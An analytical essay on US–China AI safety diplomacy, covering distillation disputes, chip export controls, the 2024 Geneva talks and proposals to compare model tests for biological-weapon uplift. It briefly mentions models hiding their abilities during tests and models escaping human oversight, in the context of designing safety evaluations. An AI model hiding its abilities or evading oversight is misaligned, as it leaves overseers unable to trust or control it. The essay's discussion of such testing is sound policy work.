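Sceptics also complain that Chinese companies were copying American models while their government talked about cooperation. The companies allegedly used distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Distillation is common, and developers often use it on their own models, but these companies allegedly used it on American models without permission and on a huge scale.

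The American AI company Anthropic made the accusation in February 2026 against three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. It said they had put 16 million exchanges through its Claude model from roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts (Defense One, 2026). In April the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, signed a memorandum on the subject. The day before, a House committee had advanced a bill that would authorise sanctions on those responsible, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026).

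In July Kratsios said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. Bessent then threatened Chinese companies with financial sanctions and placement on the Entity List, a Commerce Department blacklist that restricts access to American technology. Moonshot replied that Kimi K3's gains came from its own changes to the architecture, and China's Commerce Ministry accused Washington of "AI hegemonism", according to The Indian Express' *China accuses US of 'AI hegemonism', threatens countermeasures over potential probes*.

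Three American security agencies followed on 8 September with a public advisory that named six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. A Commerce Ministry spokesperson answered the next day, calling distillation a neutral technique and saying that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026). The spokesperson threatened countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. But in the same statement, the spokesperson said China was willing to hold "constructive and professional discussions" on AI, and didn't ask Washington to withdraw the accusations first.

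The accusations should be treated with some caution, because Anthropic and OpenAI, which has made similar complaints, compete with the companies they accuse. But the security agencies also made accusations under their own names, and a source told Reuters in November that Moonshot had begun distilling models from Google and Meta because Anthropic's and OpenAI's had become harder to use. McGuire treats distillation as part of a campaign by Beijing, whereas the accusations in the September advisory were against companies. If the companies acted on their own, their behaviour is poor evidence of what Chinese officials want from AI talks, although it shows how hard it would be to agree on what counts as theft. The 2015 pledge ran into much the same difficulty.

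In a Townhall op-ed published in 2026, on the second anniversary of the Geneva meeting, Mark Beall writes that Chinese companies cheat, distil American models and steal chips, but he still wants a deal. He argues that a dangerous AI system from a Chinese company would threaten Beijing as well as Washington, so the two governments have a reason to coordinate that doesn't depend on trust. He says many of the Chinese officials he met understood this, "even as they complained about export controls".

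### Does asking for chips show bad faith?

Beall's officials are evidence against treating complaints about chips as proof that China doesn't care about safety. People often ask for something in return for doing what they already want to do. A country that asks for trade concessions before signing a fisheries treaty may still be worried about running out of fish. Washington bargains this way too, as in its tacit deal over minerals.

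Sceptics can reply that it also matters what a government asks for in return. Lower tariffs on steel wouldn't make a fisheries treaty harder to keep, but advanced chips would help China build the models that the two governments were supposed to be worried about. This is a good reason for Washington to refuse the trade, but it doesn't show that Beijing, if it did propose the trade, was insincere.

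The export controls also look different from the Chinese side. Mallaby calls them "an act of aggression" in an interview quoted in Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*. The same article quotes Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, who thinks that publicly treating Chinese progress as illicit "will make technical safety dialogue harder, not easier". Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account with ties to China's state television, carried a warning that Washington might use safety talks to hold back Chinese technology, according to a September 2026 column in Jewish World Review.

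That suspicion mirrors McGuire's, and his plan gives it some support. He wants to widen the American lead until China has "little leverage", and then negotiate. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, agree with him that the talks should leave out export controls. But they say Washington also shouldn't use the talks to limit Chinese models, for instance by pressing China to stop releasing them for anyone to download. They would rule out trading chips for restraint, in either direction. Their approach is more even-handed than McGuire's, but the talks would require very little of either country.

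### Safety measures without chip relief

There is some evidence that Beijing will make agreements on AI without getting chips. It accepted the incident channel in September 2026, less than three weeks after the distillation advisory. In November the new chip rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi held talks in Shenzhen. China could have cancelled the AI part of the talks in protest, as it cancelled the climate talks in 2022. Instead, the Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, and The Straits Times reported no major breakthrough on chips or anything else. Bessent said the two leaders also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI.

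This counts against the strongest version of the sceptical argument, that Beijing cooperates only if it gets chips. It counts less against McGuire, who expected China to reject measures that would seriously constrain its AI, because none of these measures did. A communication channel requires China to give up almost nothing. The military understanding might require more, but it appeared in no written statement, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes. Beijing may also have stayed friendly because it hoped that Trump would soften the chip rule later.

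A better test would be a measure that requires something of China while the November rule stays in force. Washington could propose, for example, that each country test its most capable models for help with biological weapons before release and tell the other how it ran the tests. Washington would offer no chips and ask for no cut in Chinese computing power. If Chinese officials accepted, or objected only to the details of the tests, that would be strong evidence against the chips-for-safety explanation. If they accepted on condition that Moonshot could keep renting its chips, they would be stating that condition openly for the first time. An outright refusal would be harder to interpret, since they might just not want Americans to know how they test their models.

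The licence deadline of 17 February 2027 will be another test. By then, American officials must decide whether some overseas data centres can keep serving Chinese companies, and they may refuse many of them. If China then suspends the AI dialogue or stops answering the incident channel, it will be treating AI safety as it treated climate in 2022, when it suspended talks with the United States.

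## The case for narrow technical cooperation

Someone can accept most of the sceptics' case and still want the two governments to work together. Two countries that distrust each other are both better off if nobody releases a model that helps terrorists make a virus. Singer thinks a "grand bargain" that relaxes the whole AI competition is neither realistic nor desirable, but he wants a narrow conversation about the most extreme risks.

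Narrow technical cooperation has a Cold War precedent. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that stop anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Americans were safer if Soviet warheads had effective devices of this kind, whatever Moscow did in return. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) points out that the early devices were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets.

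A broad bargain would require much more than narrow technical cooperation. Kimmel gives the example of Plan A, a scenario in which the two countries declare their computing power and pause AI training by 2029. He doubts that China would agree, because it may suspect the plan is a covert attempt to contain its rise and is reluctant to let foreigners check what it is doing.

### American proposals

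Singer would start with testing. Tests for extreme AI risks are immature and mostly unstandardised. Testing a model before release is also not enough, because its developer may later update it and users may discover new abilities. Officials could compare how they organise red teams, the groups that try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the problem.

He thinks that in the exchange, neither side should explain how it prompts models to disclose sensitive data, and neither should share the specialist knowledge it feeds into models in fields like biology. He also wants American officials to work closely with AI companies so that they don't accidentally give away intellectual property.

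Singer's colleague Matt Sheehan calls his own version "AI safety in parallel". *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) describes an approach in which each government makes its AI safer for its own reasons, whatever the other does, and talks help both to do it better. For example, if Chinese researchers found an easy way to tell when a model is hiding its abilities during a test, they could explain it to the Americans. American companies would adopt it because it works, and neither side would owe the other a concession.

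Each side would also learn from the talks how seriously the other takes a risk. Sheehan thinks a long technical discussion often reveals whether people have put real work into a problem, though he doesn't expect American officials to simply take their Chinese counterparts' word that they are testing for something. A delegation that couldn't explain who runs its tests, or what happens when a model fails one, probably wouldn't have much of a testing programme.

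Sheehan admits that learning how to test for a dangerous ability can come close to learning how to build it. As a rule of thumb, he would share a technique even with an adversary if it made a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable. Nobody can measure safety that precisely, so real cases will be harder to judge than his example. When the details are too risky to share, he would have officials discuss general approaches to testing instead. He also thinks Americans could learn from China's system of registering and testing models, without copying its censorship.

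At Brookings, MacCarthy and Schonander adopt Sheehan's idea and say more about who would carry it out. Technical experts from government agencies would meet regularly, perhaps with a promise to contact each other between meetings when something urgent happened. Senior officials would come too, with enough authority to match whoever the other side sent. The experts would begin with three risks:

- models that help people carry out cyberattacks;
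- models that help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons;
- unreliable models whose bad code or mistaken advice could cause a catastrophe in critical infrastructure.

They would leave red lines and limits on releasing models until the governments trusted each other a little more. They would also keep Chinese access to the best American models off the agenda. Anthropic had already turned down a Chinese think tank that asked to use Claude Mythos.

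Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) goes further than the others. The liberal Washington think tank published it shortly before the September talks, and it wanted the governments to start discussing how they might slow frontier AI development if people began to lose control of it. It proposed five deliverables:

1. An "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns.
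2. A definition of the "genuine security threat" that would justify slowing development.
3. A working group, with a date for its next meeting, on how each country uses tests and restrictions to set the pace.
4. A joint declaration that both countries should publish their research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and on controlling models.
5. A joint statement by Trump and Xi about loss of control.

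The second item draws on a post in which China's state television asked Washington to distinguish genuine security threats from technological competition. The think tank wanted American negotiators to start from that principle. The fourth item might help the United States even if China published nothing, because Chinese developers could build the American research into models that people download worldwide.

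In September the two governments agreed on an incident channel, which is close to the first item. The prospects for slowing development looked worse. On 8 September Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress wanted the American delegation to ask the Chinese directly whether they were open to slowing down.

### Chinese proposals

Chinese scholars have made similar suggestions. Xiao thinks misuse by terrorists and criminals is the most promising place to start. The two governments could agree on types of critical infrastructure to protect from AI-enabled cyberattacks, and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of cyber activities that neither would accept. For malfunctions, she suggests a joint technical working group and emergency contact points in the relevant agencies. Unlike the Americans, she also suggests discussing AI's effects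 on children and jobs, because the governments could show goodwill there without touching anything very sensitive.

Sun Chenghao, who works at the same Tsinghua centre, wants to extend the 2024 statement about human control over nuclear weapons to Britain, France and Russia and work out more detailed rules. According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, he also wants China and the United States to assess cross-border risks such as terrorist misuse and loss of control over AI agents.

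The same newsletter summarises the conditions that Cai Cuihong of Fudan University sets for cooperation. She would exchange testing methods, red-teaming experience and incident reports, which is close to Singer's list. But she says the exchange must be mutual, and that China would not accept being "folded passively" into reviews that the United States alone had defined. Cai would presumably object if Washington wrote a test for biological risks, asked Chinese companies to take it and kept the results. She might well accept a test that experts from both countries had outlined together and each country ran at home.

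Cai also warns against using AI security as an excuse to restrict open-source models or scientific exchange, and she opposes a closed club of a few technological powers. The Brookings proposal fits her first point because it would not press China to give up open models. Her second point could slow cooperation if it meant inviting dozens of other countries before the two with the most advanced models had agreed on anything.

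The overlap between the Chinese and American lists suggests that negotiators could put together an agenda fairly easily if their leaders wanted one.

### Kimmel's poll

In 2026 Kimmel asked thirteen people to rate twelve possible topics for official US–China talks on AI. Seven were former US officials who had taken part in official dialogues with China under Obama, Trump or Biden, and the other six worked on unofficial dialogues or AI safety. They scored each topic from 1 to 5 for feasibility (the chance that official talks would make meaningful progress) and for value (how much the topic mattered for reducing serious risks from advanced AI). Some of the topics came from *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, a 2025 policy paper by Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues.

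Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable, but they disagreed about whether it would work. The former officials put only two topics above 50 percent for feasibility: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to close security holes in open-source software. The second group was more optimistic about nearly every topic. When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, four topics came out ahead:

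- AI that helps people make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons;
- biosecurity controls on models;
- risks from terrorists and other non-state actors;
- nuclear risk.

He recommends starting with a working group on one or two of them. The group would first exchange information that is easy to share and take on harder technical and political work later.

Scores from thirteen people are weak evidence. Kimmel found them through his own professional connections and, in the second group, some referrals. In a group of six, one person changing a score from 2 to 5 moves the average by half a point, which could easily change the ranking of the twelve topics. The officials had all worked for the American side, so their feasibility scores are at best informed guesses about what Beijing would accept.

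The gap between the two groups is a little more believable than the ranking, because it appeared on almost every topic and has an obvious explanation. People who have sat through failed negotiations with China expect less from the next one. But the diplomats Kimmel knows may also be more pessimistic than most.

### What the unofficial dialogues have produced

Many of these ideas have been discussed for years in unofficial dialogues. Kimmel cites Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, which counted twelve such dialogues between China and the West. That count doesn't show whether anyone in government listened.

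The Brookings-Tsinghua series had been running for seven years by mid-2026. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), two American participants, Ryan Hass and David Edelman, explain that the series lets people try out ideas that their governments can later disown. Edelman says officials rarely have time for "100-hour dialogues" and "50-page studies" of their own. The series has produced a shared glossary, but neither man names a government decision that came out of the talks. Xiao takes part on the Chinese side, so some of the agreement between her proposals and the American ones may come from years of talking to the same people.

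Another group of experts met in Thailand in May 2024, at about the same time as the official talks in Geneva. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* describes one of the group's exercises, in which an algorithm malfunctions and one country's weapon kills a pilot from the other. The participants quickly saw that neither country would believe it was an accident. A former American official said this showed the Chinese participants that general principles weren't enough.

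The group had already worked on shared definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons. In Thailand the Americans hoped to finish proposed standards for testing military AI, including how to investigate an accident so that the other country could trust that the fault had been fixed. They had discussed their plans with Pentagon officials and were due to report back afterwards. This gave them a fairly direct channel to the US government, although it doesn't show that the Pentagon adopted anything.

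A participant in unofficial dialogues told DefenseScoop anonymously that without such talks, AI probably wouldn't have been among the results of the November 2023 summit between Biden and Xi, because officials first had to get comfortable with such a complicated subject. This is plausible, but participants like to think their meetings mattered, and the article quotes no serving official who confirms the claim.

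Through the International Dialogues on AI Safety, scientists from China and the West have agreed on "red lines" that AI development should not cross. At their Venice meeting, they suggested joint research on ways to verify claims about AI systems. Xiao says such groups already discuss many of the technical issues and that the main obstacles are "less technical than political". If she is right, another statement from scientists won't change much by itself.

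Singapore has also organised meetings that include Chinese and American experts. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) set out the research priorities agreed there by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei. One priority is to measure how much a model helps a would-be attacker make biological or chemical weapons. Contributors came from the AI safety institutes of Japan and South Korea, Britain's AI Security Institute and a think tank under China's industry ministry, but the list includes no US government agency.

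### Comparing tests for biological weapons

Suppose the American and Chinese governments agree to compare how they test whether a new model would help someone make a biological weapon.

The two sides start by describing the person they are worried about, such as a biology graduate with little laboratory experience who wants to make a known disease agent. Neither side names the agents that worry it most. Even this conversation could disclose information by accident, a risk that *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) warns about. If the Americans keep bringing up viruses designed by AI, the Chinese may conclude, rightly or wrongly, that an unreleased American model is getting good at designing them.

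Next, the two sides explain the design of their tests. In one design, half the volunteers get the model and the other half get only the internet. Everyone does harmless tasks that need skills similar to those for dangerous ones, and the testers compare the results. The governments can tell each other how many volunteers they used, how long the test lasted and who marked the answers. They keep the questions and the marking scheme to themselves, because these could show which steps are hard and how to get past them. Bucknall and colleagues add that a good numerical measure of a dangerous ability could guide someone trying to build a model with that ability.

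The most sensitive part of testing is elicitation, or getting the model to perform as well as it can. A determined attacker won't give up after one refusal, so testers try many prompts or train the model further on biology. Each government can say, for instance, that it turned the safety filters off and spent three weeks on elicitation. But it shouldn't share its prompts or training methods, because these may also improve a model's performance on other tasks. Telling models to "think step by step" greatly improved their results on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some of their products.

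Each government then tests its own country's models with its own staff. They would learn more from a joint test, but visiting staff would need access to the models or the computers running the test, and could tamper with either.

Finally, the governments compare what they do with test results. Chinese officials might say that a developer whose model fails must add safeguards and test it again before release, and American officials might ask who checks that this happens. Neither side shares its scores for unreleased models. Still, when a country suddenly starts testing for a new danger, its rivals may guess that its models are close to posing that danger.

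The two governments could also each test the same model, one that anyone can download. If the Americans got far more dangerous help out of it than the Chinese did, the Chinese would learn that their test was too weak and that the Americans had better elicitation methods, but not what those methods were.

Both governments would have to send the right people to the talks. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine American agencies and offices that could contribute, but none that is clearly responsible for model testing, and it describes a similar problem in China. If Washington sent biologists and Beijing sent diplomats, they would probably get no further than the general description of the attacker.

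Bucknall and colleagues, including Singer, think rivals would find it harder to cooperate on testing than on verification or shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident. But they don't say governments should avoid cooperating on it.

Guest and Williams would rather share tests of whether a model can escape human oversight. A rival could do harm with advice on getting a model to design weapons, but would have less obvious use for a model that escapes its own operators. Beijing may be less interested in this subject, however. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), an account of the AI conference in Shanghai, says that proposals about loss of control are unlikely to win support from Chinese authorities, while those about cyber, biological and chemical misuse may do better.

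The Center for American Progress is more hopeful. It argues that the Communist Party has a selfish reason to care about loss of control, because a rogue AI from an American company could cause chaos across China and threaten the Party's rule. Negotiators could find out whether the Party does care by proposing both kinds of test and seeing which one China accepts.

### Objections from both sides

People who are very worried about AI may think narrow technical cooperation is far too little. After comparing tests, a government could still let a company release a model that had failed. If AI systems soon do most of the work of building their successors, officials in both capitals might see the danger coming but have no agreed way to slow down. The Center for American Progress says that AI control needs time more than anything else, and exchanging methods doesn't create much of it.

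Sheehan concedes that his approach "might well prove insufficient" and that governments would then have to adapt quickly. He argues that they have to start somewhere, and that binding agreements are probably out of reach for now. The testing work would also help with a later agreement, since the two countries can't promise to hold back dangerous models until they can tell which models are dangerous. This is a good argument if governments have many years to build on the early work, but if they have only one or two, they may need to discuss limits at the same time, as the Center for American Progress wants.

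Hawks worry that even narrow cooperation would help a rival. Safety research often makes models more useful as well as safer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, makes models easier to steer and therefore easier to sell or put to military use. Bengio and colleagues say that doubts about the reliability and security of AI agents are holding back their adoption, so a Chinese company that learned to make its agents safer might also win customers. Spying is another concern. The former official who spoke to DefenseScoop assumed that somebody at every meeting had the job of collecting information on the Americans.

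Supporters reply that the governments can choose what to share. The hawks' objection is much stronger against sharing elicitation methods or expert knowledge of pathogens, which Singer would withhold anyway, than against agreeing on what counts as an AI incident. Americans also gain when Chinese models are safer, because anyone can download many of them. Bengio and colleagues estimate that open models are three to twelve months behind the best closed ones. If a Chinese company released an open model that could help someone make a virus, Americans would be in danger no matter how carefully American companies guarded their own models.

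## The first official talks, 2023 to 2024

The two governments held official talks on AI risk only once before 2026, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed to the talks six months earlier at a summit in Woodside, near San Francisco. In August 2024 China announced a second round, but it never took place. Whether this counts as an American refusal depends on who initiated the talks and who let them lapse.

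### Who proposed the talks

In their accounts of the Woodside summit, neither government said whose idea the AI talks were. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) says the two leaders together affirmed the need to address "the risks of advanced AI systems" through government talks. *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists "China-U.S. government talks on AI" among the things the presidents agreed on, next to a working group on drugs.

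The Americans seem to have moved first. On 16 and 17 September 2023, two months before the summit, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, spent about twelve hours in Malta with China's foreign minister, Wang Yi. A US official said the Americans had told China they were ready to cooperate on AI, drugs and climate change, according to a Reuters report carried by BusinessLIVE (2023). The Chinese statement, as Reuters summarised it, mentioned new consultations on Asia-Pacific affairs, maritime affairs and foreign policy, but not on AI.

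American officials may have been seeking talks for longer than that. In Semafor's *U.S. and China will likely set up a channel for talks* (2023), Matt Sheehan says he had heard that the United States had approached China at various times about talks on military AI and "had gotten burned", and that American diplomats thought the Chinese weren't seriously engaging. His account was secondhand, and he gave no dates.

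China didn't need much persuading. Sullivan recalls in The Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that both Xi and Wang seemed in private to understand that such a serious technology required some cooperation. At Woodside, Xi named AI as one of the two countries' areas of common interest. A month earlier, Beijing had published its Global AI Governance Initiative, which was addressed to all countries and contained no specific request to Washington.

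So Washington probably proposed the talks and Beijing accepted. This is a fairly weak conclusion, because the evidence comes almost entirely from Americans, and "ready to work together" is far from a detailed proposal. American officials didn't emphasize AI in public either. When they previewed the summit for reporters on 9 November, they left it out of their opening remarks. A Reuters reporter had to ask about it before one of them said it might come up, according to the White House transcript, *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials* (2023).

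### From Woodside to Geneva

The two governments described their agreement differently from the start. The White House wrote about risk and safety, while Wang Yi's list of the summit's results put the talks under global governance, together with climate change (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Wang Yi Gives a Readout on the Common Understandings and Outcomes*, 2023). The Carnegie Endowment (2023) called the agreement modest and noted that its form and substance were still unclear.

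Xi also complained about export controls at the meeting and asked Biden to take "tangible steps" to lift American sanctions. The Chinese account doesn't present this as a condition for the AI talks. Still, the Americans had reason to expect that chips would come up in Geneva, as they did. Before the summit, the newsletter writer Bill Bishop had predicted that Beijing would use an AI working group "to complain about tech controls", Semafor reported. After it, Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* warned that the new channel could turn into a "ritual airing of grievances" if the governments failed to agree on common objectives. Some of Biden's critics at home also said the Chinese government couldn't be trusted on AI, according to The Washington Times (2023).

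Neither side seems to have delayed the first round of talks. Sullivan and Wang met again in Bangkok on 26 and 27 January 2024 and discussed holding the dialogue in the spring, according to the White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting with Chinese Communist Party* (2024). By the time Biden telephoned Xi on 2 April, officials expected the talks within weeks, as the Los Angeles Times' *Biden and Xi discuss Taiwan, AI and fentanyl* (2024) reported. The talks took place six weeks after the call.

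Washington secured the Geneva meeting without promising to pause its chip controls. A few days after Bangkok, Sullivan said publicly that another round of export restrictions was coming and hinted that it might be in the autumn, according to the South China Morning Post's *China-US talks in Bangkok yield ‘useful’ discussions on Taiwan, other issues*. The Chinese therefore came to Geneva knowing that the controls would probably get tighter, and they had not made relief on chips a condition for attending.

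### The Geneva meeting

Tarun Chhabra, the National Security Council's senior director for technology and national security, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American delegation. Yang Tao, the head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation. He brought officials from five other bodies, including the state planning agency and the Cyberspace Administration.

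American officials publicly set a modest goal. One told reporters they were "focused on how both sides define risk and safety here", the Washington Post reported. China could benefit from the talks without agreeing to anything. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment told the South China Morning Post (2024) that China joined such discussions to gain insight and influence, and to show itself as a responsible power.

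The two sides published separate readouts, or government summaries of the meeting, and no joint statement. The table compares the White House readout with Geopolitechs' translation of the one from Yang's department.

| | American readout | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | "candid and constructive" | "in-depth, professionally, and constructively" |
| Subject | Each country's approach to AI safety and risk management | AI risks, global governance and other matters of concern to either side |
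| International rules | "Global consensus" on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, with no mention of the United Nations | A leading role for the United Nations, and widely accepted standards |
| Complaint | "misuse of AI, including by the PRC" | American "restrictions and pressure" on AI |
| Next step | Keep lines of communication open on AI risk and safety | Carry out what Biden and Xi had agreed |

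Neither side explained its complaint. *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) points out that the National Security Council's spokesperson didn't say what kind of misuse she meant. Geopolitechs guessed that the Americans had surveillance, disinformation and human rights in mind, and expected that the Chinese had raised the controls on AI chips. If that is right, the sharpest lines in both readouts had little to do with loss of control or with models that help people make weapons.

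The meeting seems to have gone worse than the readouts suggest. Four people who were there told The Times that the Americans had arrived with high hopes and soon lost them. The Chinese dismissed worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. The newspaper doesn't name the four or identify their delegations, and it includes no account attributed to a Chinese participant.

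Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, judges the session more favorably. He concedes that it produced nothing significant, but says the two sides identified critical areas of risk that needed more work. He doesn't list these areas. If the two sides did, their list would have been a natural agenda for a second meeting.

China may also have made a proposal. *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (China-US Focus, 2024) says the Chinese asked the Americans to reverse their limits on technology transfers and suggested considering joint AI research and development projects. This would be an actual request to American officials, of the kind that critics need. But the article gives no source for it, and neither readout mentions it. It is also unclear whether the projects would have dealt with safety, and jointly developing a better model would not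 in itself make anyone safer.

The article doesn't report an American answer, though it predicted that US officials would resist joint technical projects. They probably would have, since Washington kept AI out of the renewed science and technology agreement seven months later. A critic could fairly call that a refusal to develop AI with China, but would need to know what the projects were to call it a refusal to work on safety.

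### Did China send the wrong people?

Singer faults China for sending foreign policy experts and says the United States brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks in detail. Geopolitechs similarly noted that Beijing chose the department that manages relations with the United States to lead the talks. The obvious choice would have been the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, which handles international negotiations on AI governance.

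The list of Chinese agencies fits this account only partly. Project Syndicate's *Managing the Sino-American AI Race* notes that the meeting included agencies that "actually govern AI", and that the Cyberspace Administration had issued China's only binding national AI rules at the time. People who followed the meeting from a distance may have missed this, since the South China Morning Post's report that day named only the Foreign Ministry and the planning agency as Chinese participants.

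The readouts name only the leaders, however, so it is unclear whom each ministry sent. The Cyberspace Administration could have sent an engineer who tests chatbots or someone from its international office who had never seen a test. Yang was responsible for the whole relationship with Washington, in which AI was one dispute among many, so he would probably have raised chips regardless of how many engineers were in his delegation.

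The American delegation wasn't purely technical either. Chhabra and Center made technology policy; they didn't build or test the technology. The delegation also included people from the Commerce Department, which housed the US AI Safety Institute and also ran the export controls. Given Commerce's presence, a Chinese official could reasonably have thought that chips were a fair subject.

Project Syndicate reports that China resisted American attempts in the talks to separate AI risks from export controls. Many Chinese experts, it says, considered the risks abstract or distant, while the controls were already hurting China's AI industry. They reportedly suspected that American safety talks were a ploy to lock China into second place. Sullivan similarly told The Times that the Chinese naturally see any American initiative involving limits on a capability "as being a trap".

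Geopolitechs reported that this gap had appeared in several expert meetings over the preceding months. The Americans mostly wanted to know whether China took the worst dangers seriously, especially AI that helps people make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Most of the Chinese wanted to talk about their country's right to develop AI. Some of them also thought China was already ahead on regulation, because Chinese companies had to have their models evaluated for safety while American companies made voluntary promises, so they were unlikely to be very receptive to American advice on safety.

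The United States and China came to Geneva to discuss different things. The Chinese delegation included people who could have discussed how to regulate AI, but the Foreign Ministry official leading it had other priorities. It is therefore misleading to say that the United States sent experts and China sent diplomats.

### The promise of a second round

Both governments sounded willing to continue. On 6 June 2024 Nathaniel Fick, the US ambassador for cyberspace and digital policy, said in Washington that the United States was interested in more talks. His statement suggests that Washington had not given up on talks after Geneva, although he had not led the delegation and didn't offer a date. According to China-US Focus, the two governments could, for example, exchange information on how they align frontier AI with human values.

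The firmest commitment came when Sullivan visited Beijing on 27 and 28 August. He and Wang agreed to arrange a second round of the AI dialogue, according to the Chinese press release translated in Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*. The release gives no date, place or agenda for the second round. It also reports that Wang told the Americans to stop their "economic and technological suppression" of China, but it doesn't present this as a condition for the talks.

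According to the Chinese account, a named official from each government agreed to something fairly specific, and neither asked for anything in return. Someone still had to propose a date, and it isn't known whether anyone did.

The second round had not taken place when Biden left office on 20 January 2025, but the two governments could still agree on AI. Biden and Xi declared in Lima in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

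### Why it never took place

Nobody who took part seems to have said publicly who put off the second round, or why. Sullivan has talked at some length about the dialogue without explaining this. Chhabra, Center, Yang and Yang's colleagues don't appear to have given their own accounts. People have therefore had to infer the reason from how each government behaved.

China may not have been in a hurry. Sullivan told The Times that Xi and Wang had authorised the dialogue but felt much less urgency than the Americans and "saw this as a longer-term process". A government with that attitude could let five months pass without refusing to meet. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and was in Geneva, doubts that China was as uninterested in human-level AI, or as ignorant of its risks, as it claimed.

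Both men served on the American side, and neither says that Beijing stalled. China itself also announced the second round, which suggests that it wasn't trying to avoid one. But China gave up nothing by making the announcement, and the press release left it free to delay.

Another possibility is that the Americans' refusal to bargain over chips made a second meeting seem pointless. The Chinese may have expected the same answer, and the Americans the same complaint. This is plausible, but the timing gives it little support. China came to Geneva after Sullivan had announced further controls, and it agreed to a second round in August although Washington had lifted none of them. If Beijing later made discussing chips a condition of attending, neither government has disclosed it.

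Or they may have run out of time. The first round took six months to arrange after Woodside. At the same pace, a second round agreed at the end of August 2024 would have taken place at the end of February 2025, about five weeks after Biden left office. The US election was ten weeks away when Sullivan left Beijing. The Chinese had little reason to share their thinking on AI risk with officials who might soon leave office, and even less after Trump won in November.

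This explanation is incomplete. The officials already knew one another by August and, if Sullivan is right, had a list of risks to work through, so they could have arranged a second meeting much faster than the first. The election also explains little about the three and a half months between Geneva and Beijing, during which neither government publicly announced a plan to meet again.

Timing was probably the main obstacle to a meeting, and a lack of Chinese urgency probably made it worse. The chip dispute may have cooled both sides' enthusiasm, but there is less evidence that it prevented a meeting. These conclusions are uncertain, and a single document, such as a letter, could show that they are wrong.

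Responsibility is a little clearer after January 2025. Sullivan says he told the incoming Trump team that "they should really pick up that dialogue". By his account, they took a far more laissez-faire view of AI and didn't seem very interested. He isn't a neutral witness, but if he is right, the new administration knew about the channel and chose not to use it. That would support the critics more than anything that happened under Biden. Beijing could also have asked the new administration for a meeting, and Sullivan doesn't say whether it did.

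The messages between Center's office and Yang's department from May 2024 to January 2025 would be the most useful documents. If one side proposed a date and the other didn't reply, that would almost settle the question for those months. Each government's notes of the August talks would show whether Wang mentioned chips when he agreed to a second round. The papers that Biden's staff left for Trump's might show which side had yet to reply.

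## Nuclear weapons and military AI

On military AI, the United States often sought agreements that China refused, which complicates the view of China as the only side offering cooperation. The promise that Biden and Xi made in Lima about nuclear weapons began as an American request, and China declined to join a declaration on military AI that Washington had sponsored. But by 2026 Washington was declining to sign such texts too, and Beijing was reportedly waiting for American officials to agree among themselves about a memorandum on military crises.

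### China's papers on autonomous weapons

In December 2021 China submitted a paper on military AI to the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that bans or restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. The *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, called on all countries, "especially major countries", to develop military AI prudently and not to seek "absolute military advantage". It said that people should keep weapons under their control, be able to suspend them at any time and bear final responsibility for what the weapons do. It did not mention nuclear weapons.

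China addressed the paper to every member of the treaty and proposed no agreement to sign, so it was a general appeal with little for Washington to refuse. It is more useful as evidence of what Beijing was willing to say in public. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs later mentioned the paper in a statement describing China as constructively engaged in governing military AI. Sceptics may note that the ministry also used this paper about weapons to oppose "overstretching the notion of national security" and to ask countries to remove barriers in science and technology, much the same complaint that Chinese officials make about chips. But the ministry did not make the rest of the paper conditional on these requests.

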